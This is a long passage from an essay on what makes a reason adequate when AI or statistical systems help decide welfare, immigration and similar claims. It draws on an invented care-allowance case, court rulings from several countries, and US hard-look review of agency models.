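# What counts as an adequate reason when AI systems make consequential decisions

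## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Governments and companies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a welfare payment, a loan, a job interview, a visa or a place in care. Whoever makes such a decision is often expected, by law or custom, to give a reason for it. That expectation developed around human decision-makers, who need some effort and some knowledge of the case to compose a reason. A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any outcome, or its opposite, in seconds, so the existence of a reason is now weaker evidence that anyone thought about the case. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what makes a reason adequate under these conditions.

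An invented case illustrates the disagreement. A parent claims a care allowance. The statute grants the allowance when a child needs care at home and a parent is the most sensible person to give it. The agency scores every claim with a statistical model, and it refuses this one because the score of 0.38 is below the threshold of 0.50. The file records no night-time care, although the parent gets up for the child several times a night. Nobody at the agency knows about the mistake.

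The parent asks why, and the agency has four things it could send.

It could send the score. The claim reached 0.38 and needed 0.50, which is true, and the parent can do almost nothing with it.

It could send the factors that raised or lowered the score. Suppose the average claim scores 0.55, and in this case the entry on night-time care lowered the score by 0.20, the child's school hours lowered it by 0.07, and a doctor's letter raised it by 0.10. The parent can now spot the mistake, but the list doesn't connect night-time care to the words of the statute.

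It could send a mathematical proof that the approved model, run on this file with this threshold, yields a refusal. That would rule out a swapped model or a meddling official, but the proof would be equally sound with or without the false entry in the file.

Or it could send a letter justifying the refusal by saying that the child needs no care at night and is at school by day, so it is not most sensible for a parent to stay at home to give the remaining care. Only the letter contains an argument based on the statute, and most people would probably call it the reason. But it also repeats the false entry as fact, and its author, human or machine, may have known only that a refusal needed defending.

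### Explanation, justification and operative reason

An explanation is an account of how a decision came about. The score and the factor list are both explanations, though the score explains very little. A justification is an account of why a decision is right under the standards that govern it, and the letter is an attempt at one. The proof doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it justifies the refusal under the agency's own threshold rule but doesn't establish whether that rule carries out the statute.

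Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, illustrate the difference with a company that lays off staff. If managers say that they no longer need the workers, they have explained the layoffs; if they add that a recession has cut demand, they have begun to justify them. The recession is also a further cause of the layoffs, so the example mixes explanation with justification, as people do in ordinary speech. But a decision's cause and its justification can be entirely separate. An engineer could trace the refusal through every weight in the model and still have no argument that it was right, and an official could toss a coin and happen to reach the result that the statute requires.

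People affected by a decision seem to want justification more. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that these people ask why an outcome is right, while most technical methods address only how a model processed its inputs. They define justification as the norms and values that guide a system's deployment, as distinct from text that a machine generates to rationalize a single output. The parent would presumably want a defence both of scoring families at all and of this refusal.

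The operative reason is the consideration that produced the decision, whether or not it is the one stated. In the care-allowance case, it is the weight the model puts on the false entry about nights. If the letter had cited only school hours, the parent might have spent weeks collecting timetables to rebut a point that barely affected the score. A post hoc reason is one that someone composes after reaching the decision. An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports what produced the output. A post hoc reason can be faithful, but its wording doesn't guarantee that.

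Human decision-makers have the same gap between stated and operative reasons. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, describes the American Legal Realists' view that a judge often sees the preferred outcome immediately and only then looks for legal support. He thinks that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid, and that lawyers exaggerate the importance of candour in them. Having to write down the grounds can still restrain a judge. Judges say that some judgments "will not write", meaning that the outcome feels right until somebody tries to justify it on paper. Software that can produce a passable defence of either outcome removes that restraint.

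### How three kinds of system reach a decision

A hand-written rule program is a list of conditions coded in advance. For the care allowance, a programmer might have turned the statute into "refuse unless the child needs twenty hours of care a week, or care on four nights". The computer compares the file with the conditions, and the agency can print the exact path from entry to result. That printout is a faithful explanation and takes no extra work to produce, but it doesn't justify the twenty-hour threshold. The statute's standard is what is most sensible, and somebody converted that phrase into numbers before the claim arrived. Kolářová and Schmude, using a classification from Barocas and colleagues, count welfare-eligibility software of this type as a computational expression of rules that already existed.

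A statistical model gets its rule from data. Developers supply records of past cases, and a fitting procedure adjusts numerical weights until the outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The meaning of a score of 0.38 depends on which outcomes were recorded. If the model learned from past decisions, 0.38 estimates how likely an earlier caseworker would have been to grant the claim. If it learned to predict a target that the developers chose, such as a hospital stay within the year, the score is relevant to the statute only to the extent that the target is a good proxy for needing care. An analyst can read the weights of a small model directly. For a large one, agencies rely on post hoc tools such as LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to those of a single case, and SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the difference between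 the case's score and the average score. The parent's factor list has the SHAP form, so its minus 0.20 is one of these shares and can't be used to predict what the score would be after somebody corrects the file. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that there is no apparent metric for when to use which tool, so whoever gives the explanation chooses.

Developers train a large language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. To use one on the claim, an agency would paste in the statute and the file and ask for a decision. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same process produces both the word "refused" and the paragraph of reasons. If the verdict comes first, the model writes the reasons with that verdict already in the text, and it could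 have written an equally fluent case for granting the claim if the verdict had been "granted". If the reasons come first, they can shape the verdict, because each new word depends on the words before it, but they may still omit things in the file that affected the result. The text reads like a justification either way, but the agency would need separate evidence before treating it as a faithful explanation.

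### What reasons are for

Some people hope that having to give reasons improves decisions. An official who must write down reasons decides more slowly and may discover that they have none they could publish for the outcome they favour. Sceptics reply that officials can always produce a justification. Stiglitz (2021) tested this in *Empty Reasons?* using a change in US federal procurement. From March 2011, officials running a programme for small disadvantaged businesses had to justify publicly any contract above $20 million that they awarded without competition, but not those below $20 million. The requirement cut the probability of a no-competition award by between 35 and 50 percentage points. The larger estimates came from comparing contracts just above the threshold with those just below it. In the published version, Stiglitz (2025) found that sophisticated entities had sorted themselves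 around the threshold, so the lower end of the range is the safer figure. Stack, in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, reports similar results from Stiglitz's experiments, in which people who had to give reasons kept closer to the law, particularly when they knew that someone could review those reasons.

All of these deciders were people with something to lose. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that a model does not respond to social pressure, so this benefit is lost when a machine decides. They are right about the model, but the officials who choose, buy and approve it still have reputations, and a duty to justify could influence them.

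Reasons also give people a chance to challenge a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the US Supreme Court held that the decision maker should state reasons and indicate the evidence relied on. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw 2007) interprets this as a guard against sham hearings, since the reasons have to connect to the rules and evidence raised at the hearing. The parent's need is more basic, because nobody can correct an entry about night-time care without learning that it exists and that it affected the decision.

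Mashaw thinks that courts in the United States and the European Union take too narrow a view of reasons, valuing them almost entirely as an aid to hearings and judicial review. He bases the right to reasons on respect for persons. Subjecting people to authority without reasons, he argues, treats them as objects of the law, when they are subjects who can think about what others do to them. If the right to reasons depended on a right to a hearing, people with no hearing would get no reasons. On Mashaw's view, officials owe them reasons too, even where only an ombudsman or an internal code will enforce the claim. He answers the objection that giving reasons is too burdensome with Justice Thurgood Marshall's line that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". That answer is little help to an agency that has only a score and no reasons to give.

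Reasons also guide later cases because, as Schauer observes, a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that she will carry one whenever the forecast is for rain. Schauer's earlier article *Giving Reasons* (1995) made the same argument, calling the giving of a reason "an exercise in generalization". Whoever gives a reason therefore takes on a commitment, which other considerations can outweigh but which the giver can't simply drop. Courts do sometimes drop it. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) the Supreme Court reasoned that private racial discrimination becomes state action once a court enforces it, but in later cases about wills and trespass the justices would not follow that reasoning through. Still, an agency that cites the absence of night-time care has told other parents and their advisers something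 about how it will treat them. They can't plan around the score of 0.38, and the same file may score differently after the next retraining.

The remaining purpose is accountability to the public. Mashaw points out that officials explain themselves to superiors, legislators and judges because those people can make life unpleasant for them. Giving reasons to citizens supports the same system, since a citizen who knows the grounds for a decision can report bad ones to someone with power.

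Giving reasons can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2020) argues that classified reasons still bring benefits inside government, even though no outsider reviews them. They don't help a person who wants to challenge the decision. Juries give no reasons, partly because twelve people may agree on a verdict but never on the grounds for it. The procurement rule that Stiglitz studied improved compliance, but it also reduced the number of large awards and shifted them from firms with tribal connections towards firms around Washington, D.C., possibly because those firms had better access to lawyers.

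For AI, the most important distinction is between building trust and the other purposes of explanation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanation tools are well suited to making people trust a system but poorly suited to improving decisions, respecting persons or supporting a challenge. If a courteous letter persuades the parent not to appeal, it strengthens the agency's authority but leaves the false entry in the file. The factor list would have served the parent better, though it would give other families almost no guidance. An auditor who suspects tampering would want the proof.

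### Four standards and where they divide

Four standards of adequacy differ in how they rank these purposes. The legal duty to give reasons requires the decision-maker to tell the affected person why it decided as it did. The affected person is the one whose rights, money, liberty or prospects the decision changes. In hard-look review, US judges ask whether an agency considered the relevant factors and linked the facts to its choice. Defenders of checkable correctness want people to be able to verify that a result is right without having to trust whoever produced it. Defenders of contestability ask whether the affected person can find grounds to challenge the decision, argue them and get the decision changed.

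These standards first conflict over the letter to the parent. If a sound justification is enough, it doesn't matter who wrote the letter or when. But if the stated reason must be the one that produced the decision, a letter written afterwards to fit a score is suspect however well it reads. People also disagree about whether a human must have weighed the reason before the agency sent it, and about who must be able to check it, since a proof that satisfies a cryptographer may mean nothing to the parent or a judge. Some of the disagreement is empirical, about how often giving reasons gets a mistake like the night-time entry corrected, and how much expense and delay that involves. Some is about what the reason has to justify, because an agency might show that its model decides well across thousands of claims and still be unable to explain to the parent why it refused this one.

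## The duty to give reasons to the person affected

The duty to give reasons has a longer record in court than the other three standards, nearly all of it concerning letters from human officials. A person who challenges such a letter in court may have to show first that the official owed reasons, and then that the reasons given were inadequate. Legal systems differ considerably on when officials owe reasons, but much less on what those reasons must contain.

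### England and Canada

English common law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, accepted this in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), but found a duty in the case before it. Prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder had to complete a minimum period for punishment and deterrence, which Home Secretaries fixed after taking advice from judges. In 30 to 60 per cent of cases in sample periods between 1984 and 1988, they set a longer term than the trial judge had recommended. The prisoner learned only the date of his first review. Lord Mustill concluded that it was unfair to refuse him reasons. He reached the same result on the more practical ground that a prisoner who knows only the facts of his offence and the length of his term can't tell whether the minister made a mistake that a court could correct.

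The government had argued that prisoners could work out the reasons because they knew the circumstances of their crimes. Lord Mustill replied that a prisoner knew what material the trial court had seen, but not what the judge and the minister had made of it. An agency that sent the parent a copy of the file and the score of 0.38 would fail for the same reason.

After *Doody*, the duty still depended on the circumstances. Oxford University Press's *Reasons* summarises a case in which a college sought reasons for a funding council's rating of it, and lost. Mr Justice Sedley held that some decisions require reasons because of their nature and impact, while others require them only if something triggers the duty, such as a result so odd that it needs explaining. A refusal of money for a child's care would probably belong to the first group. In 2017, in *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District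 Council*, Lord Justice Elias described the common law as moving towards requiring officials to give reasons generally, unless they have a proper justification for withholding them.

The leading English account of what reasons must contain comes from *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case. An inspector had allowed Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Gypsy in serious ill health, to stay on land she owned in the Green Belt, where planning policy restricts development. The Court of Appeal wanted a much fuller analysis from him, but the House of Lords thought his reasons were already ample. Lord Brown summarised the law. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the decision-maker reached the result, including the conclusions on the "principal important controversial issues" and how any issue of law or fact was resolved. They can be brief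 and can leave out minor considerations. They must not raise a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error, although judges should be slow to infer one. The challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons caused genuine and substantial prejudice, for example by leaving a developer unable to judge whether a different application might succeed.

Lord Brown added that he would be pleased if his summary discouraged challenges. He also quoted an earlier warning from Lord Bridge that the duty should not become a test of officials' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning". Reading letters generously made sense when the usual risk was that an official had thought properly about the case but explained the decision clumsily. Software can now write fluent letters, so a court that reads them just as generously could accept letters that have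 no reasoning behind them.

The House of Lords also confirmed that the standard of reasoning in planning cases does not rise with the importance of the decision. Canadian courts take the opposite view. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen who had worked in Canada for eleven years and had four children there, applied to stay on humanitarian grounds and was refused without reasons. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court held that fairness requires some form of written explanation when a decision has "important significance for the individual". *Administrative Law Values IV* (Administrative Law Matters) connects this rule with concern for dignity and autonomy. The Supreme Court accepted an immigration officer's internal notes as the reasons, and the notes helped Baker win because their tone gave grounds to suspect bias.

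The Supreme Court of Canada set out a fuller test in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who, unknown to him, were Russian spies living under false names. An official cancelled his certificate of citizenship, relying on an exception for the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. The court agreed that her decision should be quashed, because it was unreasonable to apply the exception to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges. It also held that judges reviewing a decision should usually ask whether it is reasonable, and that a reasonable decision is justified, transparent and intelligible. The reasons must deal meaningfully with the parties' central points and, when the consequences for someone are severe, reflect what is at stake. It is not enough that an outcome could be justified if the decision-maker did not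 justify it, and a reviewing court may not repair the decision by writing better reasons.

This last rule matters a great deal for machine decisions. It means the agency can't defend refusing the parent by pointing out that a sensible caseworker might also have refused.

### The European Union, the United States and Australia

EU law has the most general written duty to give reasons. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions as part of the right to good administration, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions, so a national benefits agency's duties come mainly from national law. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court of Justice required an institution to explain its reasoning clearly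 and unequivocally, so that the person concerned can learn why it acted and a court can review the decision. The institution need not address every relevant fact and point of law. The court also treats missing reasons separately from mistaken ones, so an institution can satisfy the duty and still lose because the reasons it gave were wrong.

In the United States, the duty comes from more scattered sources. *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 welfare case, held that the Constitution requires officials to give people notice of the grounds before stopping their benefits. Officials must also give reasons after the hearing, though these need not amount to a full opinion or formal findings. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant, like the parent, has the same protection. Section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act does cover applicants, but only those dealing with federal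 agencies. It requires prompt notice of a denial and, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one, "a brief statement of the grounds". Agencies have failed to meet even this minimal requirement. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), the agency's letter told an applicant that he had not adequately supported his claim to be too poor to post a bond. A federal appeals court found that the letter stated a conclusion without explaining it, and upheld the denial only because internal memoranda from the time supplied an explanation.

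Australian common law, like English common law, imposes no general duty to give reasons, and the High Court refused to create one in *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986). Most duties to give reasons come from statute. Under section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, people affected by many kinds of federal decision can request a written statement of the findings on material facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision.

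In *Wingfoot v Kocak* (2013), the High Court explained what such a statement must achieve. A statute required a panel of doctors to give written reasons for its opinion on an injured worker's neck. The court held that the panel had to set out its "actual path of reasoning" in enough detail for a court to see whether the opinion involved an error of law. The panel didn't have to explain why it had rejected other doctors' opinions, so *Wingfoot* requires less than *Vavilov* in that respect. But *Wingfoot* is more explicit that a statement of reasons must report how the decision-maker actually reached the result. Danish law similarly requires the explanation to be truthful about the grounds.

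### Two letters to the parent

These tests have much in common. An adequate letter identifies the legal condition that the claim failed, states what the decision-maker found on the facts that mattered, and connects those findings to the condition. It addresses the main points in dispute but can ignore minor ones. It is specific enough for the recipient to decide whether an appeal is worthwhile. No court requires a long letter, and the tests do not require an account of the decision-maker's mental processes.

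Suppose that the agency refusing the care allowance sends this:

> We have carefully considered your claim in the light of all the information available, including the result of an automated assessment. We are not satisfied that your circumstances meet the statutory criteria. We have therefore refused your claim.

This letter should fail under every test above that applies to it. The parent can't tell which of the statute's two conditions caused the problem, and the letter contains no finding of fact. The mention of an automated assessment doesn't help, because the parent doesn't learn what the model assessed or found. An English court would also ask about prejudice, which is easy to show here because the parent had a good answer on night-time care and no way of knowing that it was needed.

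A better letter might read:

> You can receive care allowance if your child needs care at home and a parent is the most sensible person to give it. We accept your doctor's evidence that your child needs help with washing, meals and medicine. Our record of the assessment on 4 March shows no care at night, and your child is at school until three o'clock. We therefore find that your child needs about two hours of care on a school day. You told us that you cannot keep a job while giving this care. We think a visiting carer could cover those hours, so we do not find that a parent is the most sensible person to provide them. A statistical model scored your claim before a caseworker decided it. The score was 0.38, and we treat scores below 0.50 as a sign that a claim may not qualify. The record about nights lowered the score most. If that record is wrong, you can tell us. You can appeal until 30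 April.

This letter would probably count as adequate everywhere, and it's still wrong, because the parent does get up at night. Adequate reasons don't guarantee a correct decision, but the letter does show the false entry to the one person who knows it is false.

The good letter would pass in Australia only if it is true. In the original story, nobody at the agency thought about visiting carers, and the claim failed because 0.38 is below the threshold of 0.50. If someone had written the first paragraph afterwards to fit that result, the letter would not describe the actual reasoning, however well it dealt with the statute. An honest letter would have to admit that the threshold settled the matter. The parent's lawyer could use that admission, because under the statute the test is who is the most sensible person to give care, and there is no threshold. The agency therefore can't turn the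 bad letter into the good one just by rewriting it, because a person or a system has to make the findings first.

### Refusals that rest on a machine's opinion

*Case 2* (Zußner, Wang and other national reporters, 2026) applies the law of eleven legal systems to an invented case much like the failing letter. A Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program produces a negative opinion, and the local authority refuses her, saying only that a licence would be contrary to the public interest. Ferrari Zumbini compared the results in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), in the same issue of the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, and found that nearly all the systems would treat such a refusal as unlawful. These are experts' predictions about made-up facts, but the agreement is striking given how differently the systems arrive at a duty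 to give reasons.

The reporters agree less about whether the authority can save its decision by giving reasons in court. Parona, writing on EU law, expects the Court of Justice to rule that it cannot, because people need the reasons in order to decide whether to sue. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that a German authority may supply missing reasons later, but only the considerations it actually relied on. German law currently forbids full automation where the authority has discretion. If the law allowed it, they argue, the authority would have to investigate why the algorithm decided as it did and tell the court. If the system was too opaque for that, the court would forbid its use in the new decision. Dutch courts can be more lenient. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, a judge could annul the refusal for lack of reasons but leave its effects in place once the authority had supplied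 some, so Ms Tramp would still have no licence after winning her case.

Ferrari Zumbini says that English law, and to some extent American law, allows authorities to add reasons during litigation. The reporters for those countries describe stricter rules. Anthony says the orthodox English rule lets officials clarify their original reasons but not replace them, though a more pragmatic approach is possible in exceptional cases. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman think a US agency could not offer any new human reasons at trial, but they rely heavily on an analogy with credit law.

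She concludes more broadly that the duty still applies when decisions are automated, but that automation changes what is needed to satisfy it. A traditional statement of reasons covers the facts and the law. Where a system helped to produce the decision, she finds a growing expectation that the authority will also explain the data, the parameters and how the system got from input to output. She also argues that the reasoning need not be a written paragraph, provided that the person and the court can understand the process that led to the decision. This seems to serve the parent poorly, because a process that could be reconstructed on request is of little use to people who don't know there is anything to ask about.

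Dutch case law is more useful to the parent. In a 2018 judgment about AERIUS, software that calculates nitrogen pollution for permit decisions, the Council of State distinguished between data entered for each decision and standard data built into the system. As Verboeket and van den Brink interpret the case law, authorities must disclose the case-specific data on their own initiative, together with the choices and assumptions behind the decision. They need to provide standard data only if someone requests it to support an appeal. The entry about night-time care is case-specific, so under this rule the parent would learn of it without asking. The second paragraph of the better letter comes close to meeting this rule, but the *Porter* test wouldn't clearly require that paragraph.

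Canadian judges have so far shown little interest in a separate test for AI. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit complained that officers had used Chinook, software that helps them process applications in bulk. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. He reviewed the decision for reasonableness under *Vavilov* and said that making the result depend on the use of AI would "elevate process over substance". This approach is simple, but it gives a court little reason to ask how far the software shaped the officer's view before the officer wrote anything.

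In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. But the case was about access to information and didn't settle what a household must be told when the program finds it ineligible.

### Whether the human standard is enough

Justice Brown's approach has academic supporters. In *Thoughts on the Black Box*, Slosser (2022) summarises his and his co-authors' argument for holding machines to the standard that already applies to people, "no more, no less". They start from the premise that administrative law has never required officials to give a causal explanation of their decisions. No agency has to describe a caseworker's neurons, upbringing or training, and even a perfect description of them would not show how the statute applies to the facts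 of the claim. The same is true of a model's weights. People need the legal basis for the decision and enough information to appeal or reapply. Keeping one standard also means the agency remains fully answerable, in ordinary language, for whatever it sends out.

To check that machine drafts meet the standard, they propose an administrative version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a judge can tell a computer's written answers from a person's. A caseworker and a machine each draft a decision on the same claim. Without knowing which is which, a senior official picks the draft that better decides the case and explains it to the citizen, then finalises it. The final version is added to the machine's training data. In a cheaper variant, the agency splits its caseload at random between human and machine drafters, and a senior official signs off every decision. Both versions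 keep adding new human work to the data. A machine trained only on old decisions, or on its own, would not take account of a new illness that doctors had begun to recognise and that ought to count under the statute.

Slosser and his co-authors offered this as an idea to develop and reported no trial of it. It's an attractive safeguard against lazy or unintelligible drafting, but it measures only how convincing a draft is to someone reading the file. In the care-allowance case, both drafters would work from a file that records no care at night, so the senior official could be choosing between two excellent letters, neither of which corrected the mistake. The test also wouldn't show whether the machine's paragraph had anything to do with its result. And if a caseworker must also draft reasons for every claim, the agency saves no labour, so it could use paired drafting only to check a sample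 of claims.

It is also unclear whether they mean the standard courts demand or the one offices usually meet. The first is reasonably strong, but a machine could meet the second while telling the parent almost nothing. Slosser describes the typical refusal as boilerplate that cites the rules and states, in vague terms, that the information did not fit the criteria, which is very nearly the failing letter above. He concedes that keeping the current standard may entrench institutions' reluctance to give details. He also accepts that the argument covers routine decisions based on written files and past cases and is less certain for hard ones, and that people may reject a letter from a machine that they would have accepted, word for word, from a human being.

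Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), argue that even a good letter explaining the decision is not enough when officials act on an algorithm's prediction that nobody can independently verify on receiving it. Acting on such a prediction, they claim, fails to respect a person's agency, because officials use the state's power against someone who can reason but do not give that person the grounds.

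Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that a description of how an agency designed and tested its system doesn't explain an individual decision. In their example, an official refuses a benefit and, when asked why, explains when and under which laws she was appointed and shows that she takes care to avoid bias. All of this is true, but the claimant still doesn't know why she refused. Information about a model's training data and error rates leaves the claimant in the same position. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that design information can count for more where a statute expressly authorises officials to rely on an algorithm, since an official can then at least show how using it fits her legal duties. They also warn that if enough decisions about welfare, bail and immigration rested on grounds that nobody could explain, people might come to see the state as governed by mysterious forces, which would reverse what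 Max Weber called the disenchantment of the world.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer the comparison with the human brain by distinguishing causes from motivating reasons. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person acts on because they believe it favours the action. A lactose-intolerant person who refuses a cake because she thinks it contains milk has a motivating reason, even if she is wrong about the milk. Brain chemistry also helps to explain her refusal, but it isn't her reason for refusing. When courts ask officials for reasons, they want motivating reasons, and people can usually give them. An inscrutable model has no motivating reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi admit that people sometimes misreport their own reasons, but they think occasional error is a different problem from having nothing to report. How often people make this error is an open question, and the argument would be weaker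 if it were common.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both think that neurons and model weights are the wrong place to look for a legal reason, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that quicker and more accurate decisions may often justify the drawback they identify. They disagree mainly about what happens when a prediction that nobody can explain forms part of the case against someone.

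That depends on what the statute requires the official to decide. Under the care-allowance statute, the official mostly decides what care the child needs now and who can sensibly provide it. The official can look at the evidence, make findings and write the better letter without relying on the score, so the existing standard works as Slosser and his co-authors hope. A bail statute may require the official to decide whether a person is likely to commit another offence. If the only basis for saying so is an inscrutable risk score, the official can write a well-worded paragraph but can't give a ground for the prediction. Courts could apply *Porter*, *Vavilov* or *Wingfoot* to that paragraph without inventing a new rule for AI, and they would have good reason to find it inadequate.

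EU law has not fully worked out how its duty to give reasons applies when EU institutions use AI to inform their decisions. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that neither data-protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps.

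## Hard-look review of the agency's reasoning

A letter of reasons covers one claim, so the tests for letters barely apply to officials' earlier choice of the scoring model, the data behind it and the threshold of 0.50. In the United States, a federal court can review those choices under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the demanding form of this review, called hard-look review, the judge checks that the agency took a hard look at the problem before it acted. Hard-look review covers individual decisions too, but it matters most for rules, the general regulations that an agency publishes in draft, opens to public comment and then issues with a statement of its reasons. If the care allowance were a federal benefit and the agency had adopted its scoring system by rule, a parents' group could challenge the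 whole system this way.

### The record and the reasons given at the time

Judges review the record, which is the evidence, inputs and reasoning that the decision-maker had at the time and kept. In the leading case, the Secretary of Transportation approved federal money for a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The road would destroy 26 of the park's 342 acres and separate the zoo from the rest. Congress had forbidden such funding unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative route, and the Secretary never said why he thought there was none. When local residents and conservation groups sued, his department submitted affidavits, written for the lawsuit, saying that he had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it.

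The lower courts accepted the affidavits, but Justice Marshall (1971), in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, dismissed them as "post hoc" rationalizations. Although he agreed that the Secretary had no duty to make formal findings, he sent the case back for review on the full record that the Secretary had before him when he decided. The judge must ask whether the Secretary considered the relevant factors and whether he made a clear error of judgment. That inquiry should be "searching and careful", but judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's.

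Marshall also limited how far a court can look beyond the record. If officials made no findings, the court may call them to testify. If they wrote findings at the time, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them about their thinking. So an explanation written at the time of the decision protects officials from further questions, and they can now have a language model write one with almost no effort.

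The older rule that courts judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave for it comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission let other preferred shareholders convert their shares into stock in the new company, but made the managers give theirs up at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established, but the justices found that courts had established no such principle. In court, the Commission also defended its order by citing its long experience with reorganisations. The justices refused to consider that defence because the Commission had not relied on its experience when it made the order.

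Justice Black complained in dissent that the majority was only requiring the Commission to "use more words". He was partly right. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026) recounts that the Commission later defended its action as an exercise of its own administrative powers, and the justices upheld it. But the *Chenery* rule keeps the decision with the body that Congress chose to make it, and the Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in 2023. An agency that lost track of why its model refused people could not defend the refusals with a better rationale that its lawyers got from a chatbot after someone sued, though *Chenery* would not stop it from getting that rationale from the chatbot just before it issued the decision.

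### Four ways to fail, and the deference owed to predictions

The modern test comes from a dispute about car safety. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that airbags and automatic seatbelts could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and the government ordered carmakers to install one or the other. Four years later, under a new president, the agency withdrew the order. It explained that manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars and that owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently, so the requirement might cost $1 billion and save few lives.

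Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, found this explanation inadequate. Even if detachable belts were useless, the agency could have required airbags, which it had not considered. He wrote that an agency normally fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or gives one so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could account for it. Judges may not supply reasons that the agency did not give, but they will uphold an unclear decision "if the agency's path may reasonably be discerned".

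The care-allowance agency could fail in any of these ways. It might score parents on their nationality, build a model that ignores care at night, call the model accurate when its own tests showed it was inaccurate, or offer a theory of family life that no expert would accept.

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court had been far more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). When licensing power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that certain nuclear wastes in permanent storage would have no significant effect on the environment. At the hearing, counsel explained that groundwater might enter the repository, but would move so slowly that by the time it reached the surface, the most exposed person would receive about as much radiation as people normally get from the air and soil. The justices unanimously upheld the assumption, although no one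 could check the prediction by waiting. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, quote Justice O'Connor's instruction that, for predictions at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

State Farm and Baltimore Gas are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. In State Farm, a judge needed no engineering knowledge to notice that the safety agency had skipped an obvious alternative. In Baltimore Gas, the prediction about nuclear waste was uncertain for everyone, and the Commission had said so. An agency's use of a machine-learning model can resemble State Farm if the agency skipped a step it could have explained, or Baltimore Gas if it made a forecast that nobody can yet verify.

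### A data point at hour 17

Courts were reviewing agencies' computer models long before machine learning became common, and one case shows how detailed that review can be. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration wanted to let long-haul truck drivers drive eleven hours a day, up from ten, and restart their weekly limit after 34 hours off duty, which could add 17 hours to a working week. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, threw out the first version of the rule in 2004. According to the D.C. Circuit (2013), Congress put that version back into force until the agency could write a new rule, and the new rule was nearly identical.

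To justify it, the agency used a model of crash risk. It had commissioned a study of more than 50,000 truck accidents, which calculated, for each hour of driving, the share of fatal truck crashes in which the driver was fatigued. The share was below 1 per cent in the first hour, 4.4 per cent in the tenth and 9.6 per cent in the eleventh. The study combined the thirteenth and all later hours into a single figure of 25 per cent.

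The agency fitted a smooth curve through these percentages instead of putting them into its model, and it plotted the 25 per cent figure at hour 17. Plotting that point so far to the right stretched the steep part of the curve over more hours and pulled the estimate for hour eleven well below the study's figure. The agency then divided each hour's estimate by the average for hours one to eleven. Between the tenth and eleventh hours, the risk more than doubled in the study but rose by 30 per cent in the model.

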